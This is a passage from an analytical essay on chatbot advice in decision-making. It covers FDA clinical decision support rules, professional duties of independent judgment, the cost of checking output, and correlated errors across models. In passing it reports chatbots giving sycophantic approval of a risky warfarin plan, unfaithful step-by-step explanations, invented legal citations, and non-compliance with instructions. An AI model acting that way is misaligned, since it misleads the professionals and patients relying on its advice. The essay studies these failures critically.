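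| Validation for the decision | Specialists, ten cases | Publisher's and hospital's experts | Company's analysts | Usually none |
| Adapts to the user's view | No | No | If the user changes an assumption | Often |
| Who obtains it | Research group | Hospital or practice | Company | Employer, or the user privately |
| Audit trail | Rules and answers | Log of alerts and overrides | Saved versions, if kept | Chat, which the user may delete |

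The table makes some older systems look better validated than they were. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by August 2024. No clinical study had measured the performance of 24% of these devices, and only 2% of the studies that were done were randomised trials.

A hospital can test a narrow system, such as a drug-interaction checker, by trying every drug pair in its database. The FDA's device centre considers it impractical to test every input that a generative AI device might receive, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A chatbot can also answer similar questions differently, and the company may change the underlying model, so a good test result in March is weaker evidence of how the product will perform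 in June.

Users can also manipulate older decision-support systems to get the answer they want. A manager who wants to raise the price of lamps can change the assumed fall in sales from 10% to 5%, but the 5% then appears in the file. A chatbot user can get a similar result just by asking why a price rise would be a good idea, and a colleague who reads only the resulting memo would not know that the question was worded that way.

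Chatbots give reasons as readily as MYCIN did, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. In a 2023 paper cited by Bokov and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues found that a model's step-by-step explanation can justify an answer while leaving out the information that determined it. People do this too, and a reason can be good even if it didn't produce the answer. But when MYCIN recommended the wrong antibiotic, a specialist could trace the mistake to a rule and correct it. A chatbot's explanation is much less useful for tracing and correcting mistakes.

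Bokov and colleagues cite research by Umerenkov and colleagues (2023) in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Okumura writes that chatbots answer questions on every subject in the same voice. A user who cannot check answers in a particular field therefore gets little warning when the advice is poor.

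Most of these contrasts come from how companies build general chatbots, but a language model can also be part of a narrow system. The lung cancer system that Wang and colleagues tested links each treatment option to the facts that would make it suitable, so a doctor can check the plan step by step. For an oxygen-dependent 68-year-old with a suspected recurrence, it ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, listed the tests that could rule it out, and named gentler palliative treatment as the fallback.

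### One drug interaction, handled twice

Suppose a GP prescribes co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, to a 74-year-old woman who has a urinary infection and already takes warfarin to prevent blood clots. Co-trimoxazole can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding.

With prescribing software, the GP does not need to think of the interaction herself. The program finds warfarin on the patient's list and displays a warning, perhaps with a link to its source. She can cancel the prescription or override the warning, and the software records her choice. However, no warning appears if a hospital clinic prescribes the warfarin and the GP's list omits it. She may also dismiss the warning unread if it is her thirtieth alert of the day.

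With a chatbot, the GP has to start the exchange. If she asks for the usual dose of co-trimoxazole without mentioning that the patient takes warfarin, she may get a correct answer with no warning about the interaction. If she does mention it, the chatbot can help much more than a prescribing alert can, by explaining the interaction, suggesting other antibiotics, asking about the patient's kidneys and drafting instructions for the patient. But if she writes that she plans to continue both drugs and repeat the blood test in two weeks, a sycophantic chatbot might call the plan reasonable, although the risk of bleeding can rise within days. The conversation may not appear in the patient's record.

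The alert is therefore better for detecting the problem, and the chatbot is probably better for helping the GP decide what to do about it. A practice that replaced its alerts with a chatbot would lose protection when a doctor suspects nothing and so has no reason to ask the chatbot.

### The FDA's independent-review test

US law counts some medical software as a device, which its maker may need FDA clearance or approval to sell. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in non-binding guidance, the latest version of which is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. To qualify for the exemption, the software must:

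1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace
2. work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
4. enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on it

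To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the output. The FDA justifies this by citing automation bias, a term it also applies to failing to act because no prompt appeared, as the medical students did.

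The guidance contrasts two programs that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. One ranks cancer drugs and can qualify for the exemption because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The other ranks treatments for depression but neither provides the reports nor identifies the best matches, so it is a device.

The FDA lists interaction alerts like the one for warfarin as examples of exempt software, provided they also pass the independent-review test. It wants the alerts to link directly to a trusted, current source. It also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

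The exemption test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so the product is exempt whether a GP follows the link or dismisses the warning unread. Exemption therefore does not show that doctors review the advice. The CORA experiment showed that even doctors who judge the cited passages can accept wrong answers.

### Where a general chatbot fits

Medical-device rules are hard to apply to a general chatbot because whether software counts as a device depends on its intended purpose. The FDA says that activity monitors are not medical devices if they are not specifically intended or marketed for a medical purpose. A company could make a similar argument for a chatbot that helps with many tasks, from recipes to tax.

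If the chatbot counts as a device, the exemption looks hard to claim. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients is not exempt, and anyone can use ChatGPT. OpenAI also could not easily describe the required inputs and the supporting studies for every medical question. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) lists consumer-facing tools and AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

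A chatbot may not stay within the rules even when instructed to. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested two popular language models. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would require authorisation, despite instructions to comply with the guidance.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that language models cannot pass the independent-review test because no doctor can inspect the long series of probabilities that actually produces an answer. This seems too strong. A doctor who reads the relevant guideline can judge a recommendation without knowing how the model arrived at it, and the FDA accepts AI as a method if the developer describes it adequately. But the FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient, and an explanation written afterwards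 may misrepresent that logic. The article is more convincing when it argues that a model may cite a real source that does not support its claim.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate these products. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and by November it had received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In the paper, the FDA considers evaluating software somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies evaluate doctors. A device would first take broad tests of knowledge and safety, and its developer would then show that it works in realistic conditions. One difficulty is that a company can replace the model behind a product after it has been tested, which cannot happen with a doctor.

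Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that formal guidance is still to come. In September MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. Europe already had a narrow one. Prof Valmed, which uses a language model to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature, received European approval as a moderate-risk device in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*

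### Whether the difference is one of kind

Like chatbots, encyclopaedias and search engines cover almost every subject, and a minister can use a search engine privately without anyone having validated it for her decision. Human consultants are even more similar to chatbots, and a chatbot can be seen as a very cheap consultant. Consultants also frame a client's problem, propose options, give reasons and draft the report, and they have an obvious motive to please the client.

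Chatbot advice arguably differs from earlier decision support because one conversation now covers work that several people used to share. A minister considering a bypass might once have got the traffic figures from an analyst, the options from her civil servants and a draft decision from her private office, and each of them could object. If she gets all of it from one chatbot, a bad traffic forecast can affect the options, the reasons and the final letter. A consultant could cause the same problem, but someone has to approve the contract and the fee, and the consultant's name is on the report.

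Chatbots seem to differ in kind from MYCIN or an automated alert, because they advise on any subject and nobody can validate them for every decision they might influence. They differ from consultants mainly in cost, speed and privacy. These are differences of degree, but they could matter a great deal, since few officials would hire a consultant to answer twenty questions a day.

The differences in scope, output and records follow from how the products work, and can be confirmed by inspecting them. It is much less certain that people rely on chatbots more than on older systems. Researchers have compared AI advisers with search tools, written guides and human advisers, but none of the experiments above tested a chatbot against an alert or a rule-based program.

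Comparisons between chatbot advice and earlier decision-support systems rest on analogy, which could mislead in either direction. Doctors override alerts partly because they didn't ask for them, whereas someone who types a question into a chatbot presumably wants the answer. The closest comparison comes from the Kenyan clinics, where AI Consult interrupted clinicians as the older alerts did. Clinicians there completely ignored 23% of the red warnings that experts reviewed, far below the 49% to 96% of drug alerts overridden in the older studies. But managers had coached some of these clinicians, and the warnings covered whole treatment plans, so the lower figure may have little to do with the language model.

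## Professional rules on independent judgment

Software can pass the FDA's test if a doctor is able to review the basis of its recommendations. The rules of her profession determine whether she has to do so before acting. Most of these rules are older than chatbots. Almost all hold the professional responsible for the decision, but they differ much more in how much checking they require.

### Lawyers

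In July 2024 the American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory because each state regulates its own lawyers. It warns that a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent checking could breach her duty of competence. She also may not rely on the tool alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim, and she should tell the client if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

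How much a lawyer should check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts need not read every contract if she has compared the tool's summaries with a subset of them and found the summaries accurate. The law firm Joseph, Hollander & Craft advises caution until lawyers know what counts as an acceptable test. This is reasonable, because even if she checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or 60 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. That rate might be acceptable for sorting old files, but not for deciding whether to buy the company that signed the contracts.

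The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited fictitious authorities. Hill Dickinson's *The use of AI and Professional Responsibilities* (2025) summarises lawyers' duty to check the accuracy of AI research before using it in their professional work, which includes advice to clients as well as court documents. In Al-Haroun, the solicitor had relied on research done by his client, and the judges did not accept this as an excuse. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), they also told heads of chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands these duties.

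The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, issued guidance on AI in May 2026. It treats using AI as a form of outsourcing, so barristers remain responsible for the work (Mondaq, *The BSB Have Released AI Guidance. Should The SRA Follow Suit?*). Barristers don't automatically have to tell clients or courts that they used AI, but they must be open about it if it materially affects the service, and answer honestly if the court or the regulator asks (Legal Cheek, *Hands off ChatGPT*, 2026).

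In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements (Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026)). Expert witnesses could use AI in this way if they declared it, and the council proposed no new declaration for lawyers' written arguments, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The difference makes sense because a judge can test a legal argument by reading the cases it cites, but a witness statement is only useful if it records what the witness remembers.

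### Judges in England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary first issued guidance on AI to judges in December 2023. The current version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), says judges must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it and must always read the underlying documents. They are personally responsible for what appears in their name, but generally do not have to disclose how they prepared a judgment. The guidance lists summarising text as a potentially useful task and does not recommend AI for legal research or analysis.

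Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Lee's *Seven key insights* quotes his view that AI is "a poor and unsafe tool" for questions whose answers the user doesn't know and could not recognise as correct.

If judges followed this strictly, they could hardly take advice from a chatbot, since they would already know whatever it told them. But some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. A judge who cannot remember which case established a rule can ask a chatbot, then read the case to check. She has no similar way to check an answer about whether a witness was lying.

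A position statement of October 2026 goes further. It says AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" and requires the judge to review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). If a tool finds a precedent that a judge had missed, and she changes her mind after reading it, the tool has changed the outcome in the sense that she would have decided differently without it. The statement rules out deference to the tool, but it presumably allows this use because the judge's own reasoning still decided the case.

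Confidentiality limits the advice further. Judges must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world, and the Bar Standards Board considers free tools generally unsuitable for legal work partly because providers can store and reuse what barristers enter. A lawyer who obeys these rules has to leave out confidential facts, and good advice often depends on them.

### Doctors

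The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI system's recommendations. A doctor who follows one should be able to explain why, and following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

This rule prohibits deference more directly than any other in these professions. A doctor who prescribes a drug only because ChatGPT recommended it breaks the rule even if the patient recovers.

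Britain's General Medical Council likewise tells doctors that they remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Under its general standards, *Good medical practice*, they may prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the treatment will meet the patient's needs. A doctor who pasted some symptoms into a language model and copied its answer could not honestly claim to be satisfied of that.

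The American Medical Association's 2023 principles would put liability on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. They would hold a hospital liable if it requires doctors to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk. As an association of doctors, the AMA has an obvious interest in this, but the argument is fair, because a doctor can't exercise independent judgment if her employer punishes her for overriding the software.

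### Accountants

The international ethics code for accountants addresses reliance on technology in more detail than the medical and legal rules do. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised the code in 2023, and most of the changes took effect in December 2024. An accountant who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. She should consider how much she will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, whether the inputs are suitable, and whether she or an expert available to her can understand and explain it.

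A company's accountant might ask a chatbot how much of £2 million in unpaid invoices customers will never pay, and get the answer £140,000. To satisfy the code, she would need to ask whether the chatbot had the customers' payment histories and whether anyone had compared its past estimates with what customers later paid, as well as redoing the arithmetic.

The code also forbids accountants to let undue reliance on technology compromise their judgment, and it lists automation bias among the biases they should watch for. The advantage of this approach is that much of the checking happens before the accountant sees an answer that could sway her.

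### Company directors in Delaware

Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, requires directors to inform themselves before a decision and to use their own judgment. If directors do so, the state's courts rarely second-guess the decision. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely in good faith on anyone else they reasonably believe to be an expert in the matter, if that person "has been selected with reasonable care".

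Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, argues that a chatbot fits none of these categories because it is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and the statute requires an expert to be a person. She adds that every case so far has involved information produced by humans.

The wording supports her view. Even if a court accepted a chatbot as a person, a director would have to explain why they believed it was competent for the task, such as valuing a copper mine, and show that someone had chosen it with care. Using ChatGPT because it was already on the director's phone would not be enough.

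Losing this protection doesn't make a director liable, because a board that consulted a chatbot along with other sources could still have been well informed. Mojica also raises the harder problem of human experts who rely on AI. If a bank bases a valuation on a chatbot's forecast that nobody there checked, the directors would probably keep their protection because they relied on a bank, unless they had reason to be suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) notes that the law protects good-faith reliance on competent experts "but not blind reliance", so it would be sensible for directors to ask where the forecast came from.

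Boards must also make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's risks. Mojica imagines a board whose AI system detects only 40% of illegal kickbacks, and worries that merely having the system could shield the directors. That question was still open in May 2026, when no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

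The Krafton opinion does not settle any of this. According to Fortune, Vice Chancellor Will noted that executives should exercise independent human judgment and not outsource good-faith decisions to an AI. But she was deciding whether Krafton had broken a contract, so such a remark would not be a ruling on directors' duties. Section 141(e) also protects board members of Delaware corporations, whereas Changhan Kim was acting as chief executive of a South Korean company.

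Kim's chats mattered as evidence. Potomac Law (2026) explains that the judge used them to establish motive and pretext.

### Irish civil servants

Irish government departments set their own rules within national guidelines. In 2026 ministers described these rules in answers to a member of parliament, and The Irish Times collected the answers. This is a selection.

| Department | Restriction | What staff may do |
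|---|---|---|
| Finance | No generating of memos for government, speeches or answers to parliamentary questions | Use AI as an aid |
| Transport | No drafting of answers to parliamentary questions or public representations | Produce first drafts of some other official documents |
| Enterprise | Staff must make their own value judgments | Use AI for research, first drafts and supporting decisions |
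| Children | No drafting without human oversight | Use approved tools, but disclose AI-generated content |
| Health | No generative AI for official work by default | Use it where there is an approved business case |

Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reports that answers to the media are off limits too. (TDs are members of the Irish parliament.)

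Most of these rules regulate who writes the text and do little to regulate who forms the view in it. A Finance official could ask a chatbot which of two tax reliefs to recommend, adopt its answer and write the memo herself without breaking the ban on AI-generated memos, even though the chatbot had in effect made the recommendation. She would break the ban if she decided for herself and then had a chatbot write the memo.

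Enterprise openly allows AI to support decisions but requires staff to make their own value judgments. The Department of Defence similarly bars AI tools from replacing human judgment in developing policy. These rules address independent judgment more directly than a ban on AI-written speeches does, but they are much harder for a manager to enforce.

### What checking costs

Where these rules permit AI, they mostly hold the person responsible, require her to check the output, and sometimes require her to disclose that she used it. But checking can take as long as doing the work. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that users cannot identify AI's errors of analysis without the expertise and slow critical thinking that AI is supposed to make unnecessary.

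Suppose a lawyer normally needs six hours to advise a tenant on whether he can end a lease early. A chatbot drafts the advice in a minute, and she can read the cases it cites in an hour, which saves her about five hours. To find out whether the draft has missed a case or a clause in the lease, she has to redo much of the research, which brings her total to four hours and cuts the saving to two. A busy lawyer will be tempted to stop after the first hour, and any omission would then reach the client.

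A common view is that people can match the amount of checking to the risk. The Bar Standards Board expects scrutiny in proportion to the potential harm, with court submissions at the high end and spelling checks on non-sensitive documents at the low end. The American Bar Association takes a similar position in Formal Opinion 512.

Checking a chatbot's draft works well for a routine letter. If a resident asks when a road will reopen, a council officer might spend ten minutes writing a reply herself, or one minute checking the date and road name in a chatbot's draft. If she misses a mistake, the council can send a correction.

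However, a letter refusing someone a disabled parking permit can look just as routine, and if it gives the wrong appeal deadline, the applicant could lose the right to appeal. The officer has to notice the difference before deciding how much to check. Ireland's bans on whole types of document are crude, but they apply whether or not she notices.

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot whether to give a blood thinner to an 80-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat who had a bleeding ulcer last year. The drug could cause another bleed, but without it he could have a stroke. To check the chatbot's answer in proportion to that risk, she should read the guideline, look at his kidney function and other medicines, and ask him what he wants. This might take 15 minutes, about as long as deciding without the chatbot.

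If she makes ten such decisions a week and one answer in 50 is seriously wrong, skipping the check would save her two and a half hours a week and expose a patient to a serious error about every five weeks. The time saved is far too little to justify that risk. The chatbot may still be worth consulting, because doctors in the experiments usually scored higher with one, but she should not expect it to save her much time. The objection that checking takes too much time therefore largely holds for the treatment, though proportionate checking resolves it for the letter.

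### What a signature proves

A signature identifies who is responsible for a decision but doesn't show that they thought about it. A doctor who copied a chatbot's answer could sign the same prescription as one who studied the guideline.

The US medical boards' guidance might lead hospitals to ask doctors for a written rationale, but this helps only if doctors write it themselves. ChatGPT could quickly produce a justification for a prescription, as it did for cancelling humanities grants. Disclosure has a similar limit. According to Ropes & Gray, some Delaware judges require people who have misused AI to certify any later use by naming the tool, identifying the passages it produced and confirming that a human has reviewed them for accuracy. This tells the court which passages to check, but the signed confirmation doesn't prove that the review took place.

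The chat itself is better evidence. If a lawyer's log shows that she questioned the chatbot's reading of a lease and rejected part of its answer, she can demonstrate some independent judgment. If she asks for advice and her next message requests a letter putting it into effect, the log suggests that she relied on the chatbot, though she may have spent an hour with the lease between the two messages. None of these rules requires professionals in general to keep such logs, and Krafton's case gives them a reason not to.

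### Sanctions

*New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (Lancefield, 2026) reports that, under the Administrative Court's 2026 guide to judicial review, people who use AI carelessly in their court documents risk paying costs, having their case struck out, contempt proceedings, or referral to a regulator or the police. In practice, judges have often been lenient. In Ayinde, for example, the High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators but decided against contempt proceedings.

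Judges seem to react more strongly when someone is evasive about an error afterwards. In 2025 a man representing himself submitted a motion containing invented quotations to Vice Chancellor Will, who later decided the Krafton case. She explains in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025) that she would have been inclined to let him refile it if he had been honest. He insisted that he had merely paraphrased, so she rejected the motion permanently, though she did not fine him.

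In *Cork v Smith* (2026), a judge found that the large law firm Pinsent Masons had misled the court twice, first with AI-invented references and then with an inaccurate letter of explanation that it had used AI to draft. According to Mondaq, he warned that AI does not "do away with the need for proper research and thought".

Fines alone are unlikely to make many more lawyers check their briefs. Suppose a lawyer saves $2,000 worth of time by not checking a brief and faces a 2% chance of a $1,000 fine like the one in Louisiana, so that the expected fine is $20. The risk to her reputation and licence probably deters her far more, which makes referral to a regulator the more serious threat.

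These sanctions also cover only a small part of what the rules require. Courts mostly acted on false material that a judge or an opponent could detect by looking it up. In one Delaware case, a magistrate concluded that a man had apparently generated his filings with AI but saw no clear sign of invented material, so she did not punish him and ordered him to certify any future use of AI. A lawyer who advises a client to settle because a chatbot recommended it may well have broken the duty set out in Ayinde, but the client would have little reason to complain.

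Regulators could test judgment more directly by picking a few recent decisions at random and asking the professional to explain each one, including the options she rejected, without the chatbot or the file in front of her. This would take time, and an honest person can forget her reasons, so it would make more sense for treatment decisions and legal advice than for letters about roads.

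## When many decision-makers consult the same few models

Professional rules apply to one decision-maker at a time. If a hundred officials ask the same chatbot, each could check its answer as carefully as the rules require and still make the same hard-to-spot mistake. This is a correlated error, one that decision-makers share because their advice has a common source. Researchers call widespread dependence on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single disease.

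### Why good advice can make a group less accurate

Suppose a hundred councils each estimate the cost of a bypass, and the finance ministry budgets for the total. If some councils guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel. For n equally accurate estimates, each with an error variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the average has an error variance of

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

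If the errors of 100 advisers (n = 100) each have variance σ² and are independent (ρ = 0), the average of their estimates has variance 0.01σ². With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.505σ², almost the same as for the average of two independent estimates. Adding more advisers would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below ρσ².

Suppose each council's estimate is typically off by £10 million (the standard deviation of its error) and the errors are independent. The total is then typically off by £100 million. The councils start consulting a chatbot that is as accurate as they are but makes the same error for all of them, perhaps because it underestimates how fast building costs will rise. If each council averages its own estimate with the chatbot's, its typical error falls to about £7 million. But the typical error of the total rises to about £500 million, because every estimate now includes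 part of the chatbot's error. Each council therefore has good reason to be pleased with advice that makes the ministry's budget much less reliable.

Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. Suppose ten agencies each decide whether a food additive is safe, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one is wrong in 40% of cases, but all ten are wrong together only about once in ten trillion. If they all follow one adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, an average of 0.5 agencies are still wrong per additive, but all ten are now wrong together in 5% of cases and right in the rest.

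If the harm from each agency's mistakes adds up, ten agencies sharing one adviser is as bad as ten using separate advisers. Sharing is worse if agencies can learn from each other, because an agency that disagrees with the other nine has a reason to look again, and no agency gets that warning when all ten make the same mistake.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Competitors can also lose by sharing an algorithm that is better than their own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. In some cases, each firm does better with the algorithm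 whatever its competitor does, yet the two people hired would be better on average if neither firm used it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is outstanding, and the other two are equally ordinary.

| Where the ranking places her | Algorithm | A firm's own evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 60% |
| Second | 10% | 20% |
| Third | 15% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever the algorithm ranks her first or second, which is 85% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm makes a fresh judgment and prefers her to the remaining candidate 70% of the time, so one of the two firms hires her 88% of the time overall. But neither firm wants to be the only one to give up the algorithm, because switching to its own evaluators while its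 competitor keeps the algorithm would lower its chance of hiring her from 42.5% to about 39%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but under one well-known model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, both firms gain from using it.

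The losses in their examples are also small. In one with three candidates, using the algorithm lowers the overall quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious threat to overall welfare there.

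The result also depends on decision-makers competing for something scarce, as when two firms want to hire the same person. One minister's decision to build a bypass doesn't stop another from building one, so the argument applies better to contracts, grants and investments than to most official decisions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those without interviews were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of them were unfairly excluded.

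In another simulation, where each firm hired one person, successful applicants got jobs they liked more when every firm used the same model, because strong candidates received several offers. Firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models from several companies, even though those models make more similar mistakes than randomly chosen models do. Accuracy therefore seems to have helped the firms more than diversity did.

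### Whether different models make the same mistakes

People use different chatbots, but this helps less if the models behind them make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested for shared mistakes using multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

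Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of it. If the key is wrong, two accurate models that give the right answer will appear to share an error.

Shared errors can mislead anyone who asks several models and trusts the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

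*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often leading models make the same mistakes when judging which of two responses is better. On one test, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. For n advisers whose errors correlate at ρ, the effective number of independent advisers is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If errors on a minister's questions were as correlated as on this test, agreement among three leading chatbots would be worth about 1.6 independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

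The correlation with weaker models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding a weaker model to a panel therefore brings in more independent evidence but can also bring in more mistakes, and the most diverse panel was not always the most accurate.

An average correlation can also understate the risk that every adviser fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all answered the same 3.3% of questions incorrectly in one test. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicts 0.11%. The 3.3% comes from only 16 questions, and a few errors in the answer key could inflate it. But if it is even roughly right, ten agencies that each chose a different model would get much less protection against shared errors than they expected.

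### Metaphors, slogans and similar answers

Many requests for advice have several right answers, unlike multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They used software to score how similar the responses were, after converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe an iPhone case.

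Jiang and colleagues could judge how high these scores were only against responses to unrelated requests, which scored 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 just because they shared a subject and a format. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

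Neither study compared the models with people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80.5% of responses to a request for a metaphor about time mentioned a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may have learned the habit from them. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare the two and found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

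Users can counteract some of this. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors that avoided clichés or the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. A manager who wants unusual options could ask for ones that most chatbots would leave out. But the result for metaphors may not apply to policy, and an unusual option isn't necessarily a good one.

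### The same strategy for every company

*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research closer to the advice executives want. A team led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, which summarised its work in *Harvard Business Review*, gave seven models business dilemmas in 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma required a choice between two strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to assist them. The models usually favoured the same strategy, and in many cases still did when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons.

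The researchers expected good advice to vary with the company's situation, and concluded that the models were following managerial fashion. This is plausible, but agreement alone doesn't show that the advice was wrong, since helping workers do more may be the better choice in most of the scenarios.

Advice that is right for each company on its own can be wrong if they all follow it. Suppose a town has three cheap hotels, and its visitors would support one expensive one. A chatbot could correctly advise any one owner to move upmarket to raise profits. If all three follow the advice, they will compete for the same few wealthy guests, and visitors on a budget will have nowhere to stay. The chatbot could help only if it had information about the other owners' plans.

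Shared mistakes are easier to identify in forecasting because researchers can compare forecasts with what happened later. Chen and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o, which extended recent trends in returns too far. When they repeated one test, for the US stock market as a whole, forecasts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.67. Both of these models also extrapolated from recent returns, which is more worrying than the correlations alone, since two good forecasters with the same data would also agree.

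Changing GPT-4o's instructions reduced its extrapolation by only about 30%, even in the best of several attempts. People extrapolate too, so when an investor consults a chatbot to correct his optimism, the chatbot may well confirm it.

### Herding in finance

Herding means that many investors make the same trades at the same time. If a hundred funds hold the same bond and their models all classify an announcement as bad news, the funds may all try to sell at once, even though each fund's decision could be sensible on its own. The price then falls further than the news justifies, which can force other funds to sell.

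*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions among the authorities that have warned that AI could threaten financial stability through herding and concentration, meaning dependence on a few suppliers. The paper also cites an Investing.com survey in which 62% of investors reported using AI tools for investment decisions and 24% were concerned about herding. As in other surveys, those who reported using the tools may not have followed their advice.

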